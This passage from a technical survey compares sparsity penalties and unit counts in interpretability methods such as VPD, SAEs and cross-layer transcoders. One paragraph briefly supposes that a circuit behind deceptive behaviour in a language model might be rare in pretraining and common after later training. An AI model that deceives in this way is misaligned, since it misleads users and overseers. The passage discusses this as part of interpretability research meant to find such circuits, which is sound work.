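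Grouping the pieces after training also makes the removal test stricter than it needs to be. Suppose two pieces write $+3$ and $-3$ along the same direction on some input, so their effects cancel. Removing only one changes the output, so both count as active. If they belonged to a single component, training would scale them together, the total would stay zero, and the component would be inactive. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how often this matters in practice. They suggest a future method could group the pieces during training and so reach a shorter description.

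A shorter description of the weights might not be a simpler explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues want a short account of the computation, including its nonlinear steps, and they note that the description length of the active weights is only a proxy for this. They have no general measure of how simple a component's computation is. They added their penalty on frequent use because measuring rank had not identified rank-one pieces that served several unrelated functions.

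## Charging for how often a unit is used

A rank charge treats all rank-one matrices as equally simple. But two rank-one matrices can add up to another rank-one matrix, whether or not they have anything to do with each other. All they need is a common direction to read from or write to. If both read from $v$, for example, then

$$u_1v^\top+u_2v^\top=(u_1+u_2)\,v^\top$$

### Sixty-four circuits in eight pieces

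Bushnaq and colleagues take their cleanest example from Alex Gibson's *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025), which fits many small circuits into one network, provided each input needs exactly one of them. Gibson divides each layer's neurons into blocks. The input determines which two blocks are used, and the activations alternate between them from layer to layer. At every step, the network turns off every block except the next one by adding a huge negative bias to the others. In the version Bushnaq and colleagues describe, 64 circuits fit into layers of width 21, and groups of eight circuits share their source or target neurons.

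Suppose each block is a single neuron. The weights from eight source neurons to eight target neurons form an 8 by 8 matrix, and each of its 64 entries belongs to a different circuit. A matrix with one nonzero entry has rank one, so the 64 circuits are 64 rank-one pieces. But a whole column also has rank one, because all its entries read from the same source neuron. The matrix is therefore also the sum of just eight rank-one pieces, one for each column.

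If a source neuron has the value 3 and its column begins $(2, 1, 5)$, the column writes 6, 3 and 15. When the input selects the first target, the biases remove everything but the 6, which the single entry would have written on its own. Either way, one rank-one piece is active and the output is the same. Counting active pieces or adding up their ranks therefore doesn't favor the 64 circuits over the columns, even though each column combines eight computations that never occur together. Grouping the pieces after training doesn't help, since it can only merge them further.

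Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in some of their decompositions. A piece sometimes took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activation's overlap with the piece's read direction was strongly positive or strongly negative. Such a piece writes $u$ on some inputs and $-u$ on others, and the neurons that follow may respond to the two quite differently. When the researchers had a language model label the pieces, they told it that positive and negative examples could correspond to different roles.

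### A penalty that grows faster than use

Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds a penalty on frequent use. Let $s_c$ be the number of token positions in a training batch at which piece $c$ is causally important, and let $N$ be the number of positions in the batch. If every causal importance is exactly 0 or 1, the two sparsity penalties add up to a multiple of

$$\frac1N\sum_c\Big(s_c+\beta\,s_c\log_2(1+s_c)\Big)$$

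with $\beta=0.5$. The first term counts active pieces. The second is the frequency penalty. If $f=s_c/N$ is the fraction of positions that need the piece, this penalty grows roughly as $f\log_2 f$, once the first term has absorbed a part proportional to $f$. The 1 inside the logarithm keeps it defined for pieces with no uses.

Take a piece that is active on half of $N$ inputs, and split it into two pieces that are active on a quarter each. Leaving out $\beta$, the factor $1/N$ and the 1 in the logarithm, the frequency penalty falls from $\tfrac N2\log_2\tfrac N2$ to

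$$2\cdot\tfrac N4\log_2\tfrac N4=\tfrac N2\log_2\tfrac N2-\tfrac N2$$

The split saves $N/2$, or one bit for each use, and leaves the first term unchanged. Splitting a piece into eight equally common parts saves three bits per use, so the 64 circuits now score better than the eight columns. The saving per use depends only on the proportions of the split. This is an advantage over, for example, a penalty on $f^2$, which would save a hundred times less per use for a piece active on 0.1% of inputs than for one active on 10%.

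The batches contained 64 sequences of 512 tokens, or 32,768 positions. At that size, the two penalties together charge a common piece several times as much per use as a rare one:

| Piece is active at | Uses per batch | Charge per use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 position in 32,768 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 1,024 | 32 | 3.5 |
| 1 in 32 | 1,024 | 6.0 |
| 1 in 2 | 16,384 | 8.0 |
| every position | 32,768 | 8.5 |

The frequency term accounts for most of the charge on any piece used more than three times per batch, despite its smaller coefficient. It has little effect on very rare computations. If a mixed piece is active only once in a batch, splitting it saves nothing.

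Splitting also has a drawback, because an input that needs both computations activates two pieces instead of one. For two computations that each occur at 1% of positions, splitting lowers the total only if fewer than about 16% of the positions that need one also need the other.

### Why a common piece might need more digits

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm with an argument about rounding. A sender stores each number in a piece with $b$ bits, which shifts the piece from its ideal value by about $\delta=a_12^{-b}$. They assume that the shift has no effect on inputs that don't need the piece. On each input that does, it increases the difference between the decomposition's output and the original model's by about $a_2\delta^n$, where $a_1$, $a_2$ and $n$ are the same for all pieces. Over $s$ uses, the total increase is $s\,a_2\delta^n$. Keeping this below a fixed limit $\varepsilon$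 requires

$$b>\tfrac1n\log_2 s+\text{a constant}$$

With $n=2$, a piece used four times as often needs one more bit for each of its numbers, the same growth as in the classical rule of $\tfrac12\log_2N$ bits per parameter. The last step is to count those bits at each use, so a piece with $s$ uses adds a term proportional to $s\log_2 s$, which is the frequency penalty.

### Names and storage pull the other way

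The formulas allow two checks that Bushnaq and colleagues do not report. The first is on the length of names. If names have the best length for their frequency, a piece that is active on half of all inputs has a 1-bit name, and each of the two pieces that replace it has a 2-bit name. There are $N/2$ uses before and after the split, so the total length of the names grows from $N/2$ bits to $N$. The second check is on storage, which the sender may count only once.

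| Charge | One piece, half of inputs | Two pieces, a quarter each | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, at each use | $\tfrac N2\log_2\tfrac N2$ | $\tfrac N2\log_2\tfrac N4$ | $-\tfrac N2$ |
| Names | $\tfrac N2$ | $N$ | $+\tfrac N2$ |
| Precision, once | $\log_2\tfrac N2$ | $2\log_2\tfrac N4$ | $+\log_2\tfrac N8$ |

When the name charge and the frequency penalty have equal weight, the longer names exactly cancel the saving in precision. The same holds for any other split into parts that are never active together, because the name charge is $-f\log_2f$ and the frequency penalty is $f\log_2f$. Only the charge for each active piece remains, and that charge caused the original problem. The conflict doesn't appear in the formula from Braun and colleagues because it gives all pieces names of the same length, and adding one piece barely changes that length.

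Equal weighting is a choice. In the derivation, $b$ is the number of bits for a single number, and a rank-one piece of a 768 by 768 matrix takes 1,535 numbers. With $n=2$, halving the frequency of such a piece saves about 768 bits per use, while the longer name adds one bit. Splitting therefore saves far more bits than it adds if the reader has to receive all the weights at every use.

If the reader receives the vectors once and keeps them, the incentive reverses and favors leaving the unit whole. For a million inputs, storing the two pieces takes about 13,000 bits more than storing the unsplit unit. Even if the two pieces share a read or write vector, so the sender stores three vectors instead of four, the split adds about 6,500 bits.

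The penalty therefore requires the sender to fix the dictionary's precision in advance, from the total error over the whole dataset, and the reader to still go through all of a piece's digits on every input that needs it. These requirements are hard to reconcile, because someone who receives the explanation of a single input doesn't need extra digits for a piece just because it is common elsewhere. And if the sender's bits are counted at each use, the best way to meet a fixed total error is to give every piece the same precision. An extra bit for a common piece adds more to the total length than an extra bit for a rare one, but it also removes proportionally more error.

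The argument also assumes that an error in a piece does equal harm every time the piece is used. This is false for Gibson's circuits. In a column that combines eight of them, an error in one entry affects only the circuit that depends on that entry. A sender can already store each entry as precisely as its circuit requires, so splitting the column into separate pieces saves no precision. The best reason for the penalty is that it separates computations that occur on different inputs.

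### Effects in training

Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the form of the frequency penalty largely by "empirical iteration". They are not confident that it is the best choice, but found that it worked well enough. In their experience, giving the penalty too little weight produces fewer pieces that mix more functions. They suggest starting with half the weight of the penalty on active pieces, and lowering the active-piece penalty if the frequency penalty makes the decomposition too sparse. Their listed training runs include a control without the adversarial loss but none without the frequency penalty, so the size of the penalty's effect on the language model's decomposition is unknown.

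A reader of the forum post by Bushnaq and colleagues worried about relying on sparsity across tokens at all, because the circuits most worth understanding may be useful on many tokens. For instance, a circuit behind deceptive behaviour might be active on one token in 10,000 during pretraining and far more often after later training. The formula above penalises a piece active on one token in four nearly four times as much per use as a piece active on one in 10,000.

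A high penalty does no harm if the piece can't be split. But the penalty favors splitting one general computation by context just as much as separating two unrelated ones. The requirement that inactive pieces be removable in any combination limits such splits. Each half would have to perform the whole computation on its own inputs and contribute nothing on the other half's, which is possible only if the read directions can distinguish the activations in the two contexts.

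Some evidence suggests that runaway splitting is rare. Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with half and with four times the usual number of available pieces. In the MLPs, only 2.7% of the pieces in the smaller decomposition wrote in nearly the same direction as more than one piece in the larger one. This measure would miss a split whose halves write in different directions.

### Decompositions without a frequency charge

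Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only the parts of a network that process a chosen set of inputs, and leave everything else to one full-rank remainder per matrix. Their training objectives for language models penalize pieces for being active, but not for how often they are active. For the two prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", they found 77 pieces in a four-layer model. The full decomposition of the same model activates 1,708 pieces on those prompts.

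Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute part of the difference to merging. Suppose two pieces in one matrix are active together on all the chosen inputs, and their overlaps with the activation are always 2 and 3. Together they write $2u_1+3u_2$, and a single rank-one piece can write the same thing. Unlike Gibson's columns, this piece need not equal the sum of the originals as a matrix, as long as it gives the same output on the chosen inputs. A frequency penalty would not separate the two originals, because they are used on the same inputs and splitting them would double the penalty. The remedy is to choose data in which some inputs use one piece without the other.

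The targeted pieces could still be very specific. In a 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the write directions of pieces for the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The model then completed the first with "pd" and the second with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed. In a decomposition for CSS, the language that styles web pages, one piece was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. So a method can find specialised pieces without penalising frequent use, at least when the data are narrow. However, the researchers had selected these pieces for being specific, and the experiments did not compare training with and without the penalty.

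A forum post, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, reports that tuning a single scale factor destroyed a 67-million-parameter language model's ability to predict German. Showing that the factor affects only German would also require measuring any damage to the model's predictions on other text.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) instead ties each rank-one piece to a feature of the activations. An SAE-style encoder selects 32 features per token on average, and each selected feature switches on one piece. The features must reconstruct the activations, and the pieces must reconstruct the weight matrix's output. A piece with two unrelated roles would therefore need a single feature to represent both.

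The comparison of this method with VPD used one matrix in each of three models. A language model was given four examples on which a piece was active and one example from another piece, and had to pick out the one that didn't belong. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | Pieces tied to features | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

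In Gemma, two VPD pieces were both active on an average of 44% of the tokens where either was active, compared with 3% for pieces tied to features. Raising the threshold for counting a VPD piece as active did not bring the scores on the larger models clearly above chance.

The result is a reason for caution about applying VPD to larger models, but it is little evidence about the frequency penalty itself, because the two methods also differ in how they select pieces, in the training signal and in whether the pieces must add up to the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues also warn that the penalty weights need tuning for each new model. When Cao and colleagues trained VPD to match the matrix's own output too, its score rose to 43% on GPT-2, but only to 25% and 24% on the other two models.

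Another option is to look for few nonzero entries instead of low rank. *Sparse Weight Decomposition* writes a weight matrix as a product of two sparse matrices and treats the coordinates between them as units. For Gibson's circuits, the result would depend on which entries one counts. A column takes nine nonzero numbers, one to read the source and eight to write the targets, while its eight circuits take two each, or 16 in total. The column would therefore be simpler if one counted all stored entries, but the separate circuits would be simpler, at two against nine, if one counted only the entries in pieces active on each input. Counting entries works here only because the circuits line up with individual neurons.

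### Short weights and short computations

Restricting units to rank one and penalizing how often they are used both favor a short description of the weights in use, which is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that rank may fail in other ways they haven't yet found, and they consider it an open problem to find a principled, general measure of a piece's computational simplicity.

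A comment on Gibson's post gives an example in which the two lengths differ greatly. Instead of giving each circuit its own weights, a network could pass along a binary code for a circuit's weights and use a general emulator to run the circuit from that code. The emulator's weights would be the same on every input and could have a short description even when the circuit it was running was complicated. The commenter added that a real network would still have to store the codes somewhere. A frequency penalty would apply to the emulator at the highest rate without showing which circuit was running.

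Weights are still a natural place to look for a general account. As *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out, they describe the direct effect of one unit on another in every context. Superposition makes them hard to read directly. Decomposing the weights into pieces addresses part of this problem, but the pieces still interact at the neurons. A piece can have rank one whether it writes to one neuron or to all 3,072 neurons of an MLP in the four-layer model. If it writes to many neurons that other pieces also push up or down, its effect can't be understood on its own.

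Bushnaq and colleagues made a first attempt to measure such interactions. For each pair of pieces that write to an MLP's neurons, they estimated how strongly one piece affects the neurons' response to the other, relative to how strongly the other affects that response itself. In the first layer, most values were far below 1. Many of the large values came from pairs that the grouping algorithm had put in the same component, or from a few pieces that interacted with nearly everything. The second layer had many more interactions, which they take as a possible sign that its decomposition went wrong. They call the measure crude, and it does not include how much an interaction affects the model's output.

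## Comparing methods whose units differ in size

Researchers usually compare decompositions by plotting error against the average number of active units. Dunefsky and colleagues, for example, trained transcoders and SAEs at several L1 penalty strengths, then compared the average L0 of each with the rise in the language model's prediction loss. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) relates such plots to information theory. It uses the number of active latents to represent the bits sent per input and treats the dictionary as shared, so the dictionary adds nothing to the bit count.

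The number of active units can stand in for the number of bits only if every unit takes about the same number of bits. This is roughly true of two SAEs with dictionaries of the same size. When units differ in size, a method's position on the axis also depends on how researchers count units. SASA, the subspace autoencoder of Dalili and Mahdavi, activates 20 blocks of six directions per token in GPT-2. The same trained model, with the same error, is at 20 on the axis if each block counts as one unit and at 120 if each direction does.

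### Latents that write to several layers

The problem also arises between two kinds of transcoder. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, studied language models with cross-layer transcoders. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads the activation vector at its own layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ contains the activations of the latents in layer $\ell'$, the predicted output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ is

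$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

In a model with $L$ layers, a latent in layer $\ell$ has one encoder vector and $L-\ell+1$ decoder vectors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a 36-layer model, where a latent in the first layer has 37 vectors and one in the last layer has two, although each adds one to L0.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten explanations because each latent can write to many layers. When several layers in a row strengthen the same feature, per-layer transcoders need a latent in each of them. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two methods on a single prompt, an analogy about capital cities. With per-layer transcoders, they found a path of seven steps that consisted entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with latents in layer 1. The average path from prompt to output was 3.7 steps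 long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder.

The shorter path may be wrong, though. An active early latent can contribute to later outputs without raising L0, while activating a new latent in a later layer raises it by one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a small network that computes a Boolean function in known steps. The cross-layer transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps that gave the same answers.

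In training, Ameisen and colleagues penalize each latent by joining its decoder vectors into one long vector, multiplying that vector's length by the latent's activation, and applying a hyperbolic tangent. The penalty therefore depends on more than the number of active latents. A latent that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers has a joined vector of length 2, while four separate latents that each write to one layer with strength 1 have a total length of 4. Before the hyperbolic tangent, the penalty on a latent that writes equally strongly to each layer grows with the square root of the number of layers, much as the penalty on a low-rank transform grows with the square root of its rank.

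Zhuo and colleagues allowed 360 active latents per token across the 36 layers and learned their allocation during training. The middle layers, which are hardest to predict, received up to 14.4 latents each, and the last layer received 0.9. Layer 3 received 13.8 although the early layers are easy to predict, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to how little it takes to write to later layers. The unexplained variance was 27.1%, compared with 27.6% for a fixed allowance of ten latents per layer. Both allocations had the same L0, but their active latents differed in average size.

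Larger latents don't always reduce the error. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports very similar classification accuracy for cross-layer and per-layer transcoders with the same number of active latents. Cross-layer latents have more parameters, so the per-layer transcoders would look better on a plot of accuracy against active parameters.

### Three counts for one language model

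Bushnaq and colleagues had to compare units of three different sizes when they tested their parameter decomposition method, VPD, against both kinds of transcoder. In their four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, VPD had 38,912 rank-one pieces. Of these, 9,972 were in use and an average of 205 were active at each position, counting those in the attention matrices. For the comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the prediction loss rose.

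They repeated the comparison with three counts:

- active units per module, where a module is one layer's transcoder or one weight matrix;
- active units per MLP reconstruction, which allows for the several layers that a cross-layer latent writes to and for the two weight matrices that VPD splits in each MLP;
- total active parameters, which allows for the size of each unit.

The choice of count matters a great deal. Suppose each method has 16 active units in every module. With activation vectors of 768 entries and 3,072 neurons per MLP, the counts are:

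| Method | Numbers stored per unit | Active per module | Active per MLP, on average | Active parameters, four MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder | 1,536 | 16 | 16 | 98,304 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 1,536 to 3,840 | 16 | 40 | 172,032 |
| VPD | 3,840 | 16 | 32 | 491,520 |

The average is 40 because 16 cross-layer latents contribute to the first MLP and 64 to the fourth. VPD has the same count per module as the per-layer transcoder but five times as many active parameters. To match the transcoder's 98,304 active parameters, VPD could use only 3.2 pieces per matrix.

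When each method was trained on its usual objective, VPD had the smallest rise in loss at a given sparsity under all three ways of counting. Its lead over transcoders therefore did not come only from counting large units as if they were small.

None of the three counts includes the bits needed to identify the active units. An eightfold larger dictionary adds about 3 bits per active unit, so L0 understates the complexity of the transcoders with about 32,000 latents relative to those with about 4,000. VPD avoids most of this growth. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number, between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed in use, whereas the number of transcoder latents in use rose almost in proportion to dictionary size.

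The counts also leave out how each method selects its units. A transcoder selects them with its own encoder, but VPD uses a separate transformer, which receives the activations entering all 24 matrices and can use later tokens as well as earlier ones. A reader who has VPD's units and the layer's input therefore still needs either a list of the active units or this transformer. The transformer has 27,648 inputs, an internal width of 2,048 and 38,912 outputs. If its first and last layers are plain matrices, those two layers contain 136 million numbers, twice as many as the whole language model.

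The transcoders also trained on less data than VPD, 500 million tokens compared with about 13 billion (400,000 steps of 32,768 tokens).

### The same comparison with matched objectives

Transcoders are usually trained to reproduce each MLP's output, including parts that later layers ignore, whereas VPD is trained to preserve the model's final predictions, which the test also measures. Because this puts the transcoders at a disadvantage, Bushnaq and colleagues trained new ones to preserve the final predictions.

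This required a choice about the inputs. In clean-input mode, every transcoder receives the activations that the original model computed. In error-propagating mode, it receives activations that contain the errors of the transcoders before it. Bushnaq and colleagues also trained per-layer transcoders with only one MLP replaced at a time. They tested each version in every mode, with these rises in loss:

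| Method | Tested as trained | Tested in another mode |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with propagated errors |
| Per-layer transcoders, propagated errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |
| Per-layer transcoders, one MLP at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four replaced |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 in all three modes | the same |

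VPD's advantage disappeared, since clean-input transcoders with 16 active latents per layer raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But a transcoder in the wrong mode raised the loss by 3, which multiplies the model's perplexity by 20. Cross-layer transcoders also did badly in the wrong mode.

Such failures can happen when transcoders learn to correct one another. Suppose the transcoder in layer 1 always writes 10% too little. If the transcoder in layer 2 trains on the resulting activations, it can learn to add the missing part. It then still adds that part when given the original activations, where nothing is missing. There is less opportunity for this in VPD because its pieces come from the original weights, and training removes them in many different combinations.

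The matched comparison shows that the training objective accounted for at least part of VPD's original lead, but it doesn't show that the transcoders with the lowest loss give the best explanations. The researchers also tested whether a language model could spot the example that didn't belong. When they ignored VPD pieces with an importance below 0.1, the remaining pieces scored about as well as latents from ordinary transcoders and better than latents trained on the final predictions.

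Unit size also affects comparisons of how consistent a method is across random seeds. For the average VPD piece, the closest match in another run had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for read vectors and 0.48 for write vectors. For whole rank-one matrices, the figure was 0.28. The cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write vectors, so two similarities of 0.5 become 0.25 without the pieces agreeing any less.

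### Equal L0 with unequal names

In the GPT-2 experiments of Dalili and Mahdavi, SASA chooses 20 of 4,096 blocks, while the ordinary SAEs choose 120 of 24,576 directions. If every possible selection is equally likely, naming the active set takes

$$\log_2\binom{4096}{20}\approx179\text{ bits}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\log_2\binom{24576}{120}\approx1089\text{ bits}$$

The table adds the coordinates at 7 bits each, the precision that Ayonrinde and colleagues used for GPT-2:

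| Per token | SASA | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Active units | 20 | 120 |
| Active coordinates | 120 | 120 |
| Bits for names | 179 | 1,089 |
| Bits for coordinates | 840 | 840 |
| Total bits | 1,019 | 1,929 |

SASA's description is therefore about half as long at the same L0. Its coordinates can be negative, so each may need another bit for the sign, which would reduce the saving from 910 bits to 790. The 1,089 bits are also an upper estimate, because directions in an ordinary SAE may tend to be active together, and a code that exploited this would be shorter. If they were always active in the same groups of six, naming them would also take 179 bits.

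The experiment at equal L0 can fairly test whether grouping directions helps when the numbers of coordinates and stored parameters are fixed. SASA had less absorption but slightly worse reconstruction. The experiment is unfair to SASA if the claim is about accuracy at a given description length, because an ordinary SAE limited to SASA's 1,019 bits could activate only about 60 directions, or 67 if we count SASA's signs.

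### Matching the comparison to the claim

A plot with the number of active units on the horizontal axis supports the claim that one explanation has fewer parts than another, but it gives little evidence about the work of reading them unless the parts take similar effort. To compare description lengths, the axis should show the bits needed to name the active units and specify their coordinates, and the methods should be compared at the same error. Active parameters are a better measure if the reader has no dictionary and must inspect the weights used on a single input.

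Showing that one method is more efficient to train than another requires comparing them at equal training compute. Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer and per-layer transcoders this way because each cross-layer latent has about half as many decoder vectors as the model has layers, while each per-layer latent has one. With the same compute, cross-layer transcoders did better on some measures and about equally well on others, since they needed fewer latents overall.

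*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* avoids counting units by plotting interpretability scores against the rise in loss. This plot supports claims about how easy single units are to describe, but not about how many units a reader must examine. No count can establish that the units belong to the original network. The tests in different modes are better evidence of that, because a faithful replacement should work in every mode.

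### The charging rules side by side

The table uses $d$ for the dimension of a feature and $r$ for the width of a block or the rank of a matrix.

| Rule | Charges for | Leaves free | Growth with dimension | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 on directions (SAEs, transcoders) | Each active direction | Names and storage | Linear with a basis, flat if some direction lies near every point | Large dictionaries and lookup tables |
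| L1 on directions | The size of each coefficient | Names and storage | At most $\sqrt d$ at fixed strength | Some redundant directions in each subspace |
| Entropy of each direction (MDL-SAE) | Each direction's name and coordinate | Storage | Linear, with a new name for each dimension | Splitting features whose coordinates depend on one another |
| L0 on blocks (SASA) | Each active block | Coordinates inside the block | Flat up to the block's width | Full blocks, even of unrelated features |
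| Nuclear norm on blocks (SASA) | The singular values of every block, once | How often a block is active | Linear if the singular values are equal | Removing weak directions |
| Group lasso with weight $\sqrt r$ | The length of each active block | Names and storage | $\sqrt r$ at fixed length, $r$ at fixed coordinate size | Blocks that use all their dimensions |
| L0 on cross-layer latents | Each active latent | The number of layers it writes to | Flat as layers are added | Early latents that write to many layers |
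| Gate times Frobenius norm (mixtures of linear transforms) | The strength of each active transform | Names and storage | $\sqrt r$ for equal singular values, or nearly flat with tanh | High-rank transforms, especially weak ones |
| L0 on experts (Mixture of Decoders) | Each active expert | Its rank and the shared matrices | Flat | Work done by the shared matrices |
| No charge (skip path) | Nothing | A whole matrix | Flat | Operations that most inputs need |
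| Name plus rank (attribution-based decomposition) | $\log_2 C$ bits plus $\alpha$ per rank | The size of the matrices | Linear with slope $\alpha$ | Merging pieces that usually occur together |
| Use times the logarithm of use (VPD) | Frequent use of a rank-one piece | Names and the size of the matrices | Linear in the number of pieces, steeper for common ones | Splitting common pieces by context |

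### What a paper should report

Readers can convert one count into another if a paper gives the following figures:

- **The size of a unit.** This includes its rank or dimension and the numbers it stores, with the full distribution if units vary.
- **The number of units in use.** The threshold matters here. The main VPD decomposition has 9,972 pieces with an average importance above one in a million, but at most 7,000 that are active at least once per million tokens.
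- **Active units and active coordinates per input.** Researchers should measure both in the same test as the error. In one of the comparisons by Zhuo and colleagues, a transcoder trained with 360 active latents per token used only 289 after training, and its unexplained variance rose from 27.0% to 29.0%.
- **Bits for names and coordinates.** The paper should state the code and the precision.
- **Everything outside the count.** Skip paths, shared matrices and selection networks all belong here.
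- **Training data and computation.** These should cover the selection network as well as the units.
- **The error in more than one test.** Rounding VPD's importance values to 0 or 1 raised the loss by 0.23 when Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to all 24 matrices, but by 0.32 to 0.42 in the comparison that replaced only MLPs. Replacing fewer matrices would normally do less damage, so the two tests probably differ in some other way.

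These figures also help interpret measures that seem unrelated to counting. Zhuo and colleagues calculated how much of the influence on a model's output passes only through latents and not through reconstruction errors. A transcoder with 452 active latents scored 0.589 and one with 360 scored 0.577, even though the transcoder with more active latents left more variance unexplained (32.2% against 27.6%). Zhuo and colleagues attribute the higher score to the additional latents, which provide more paths for influence.
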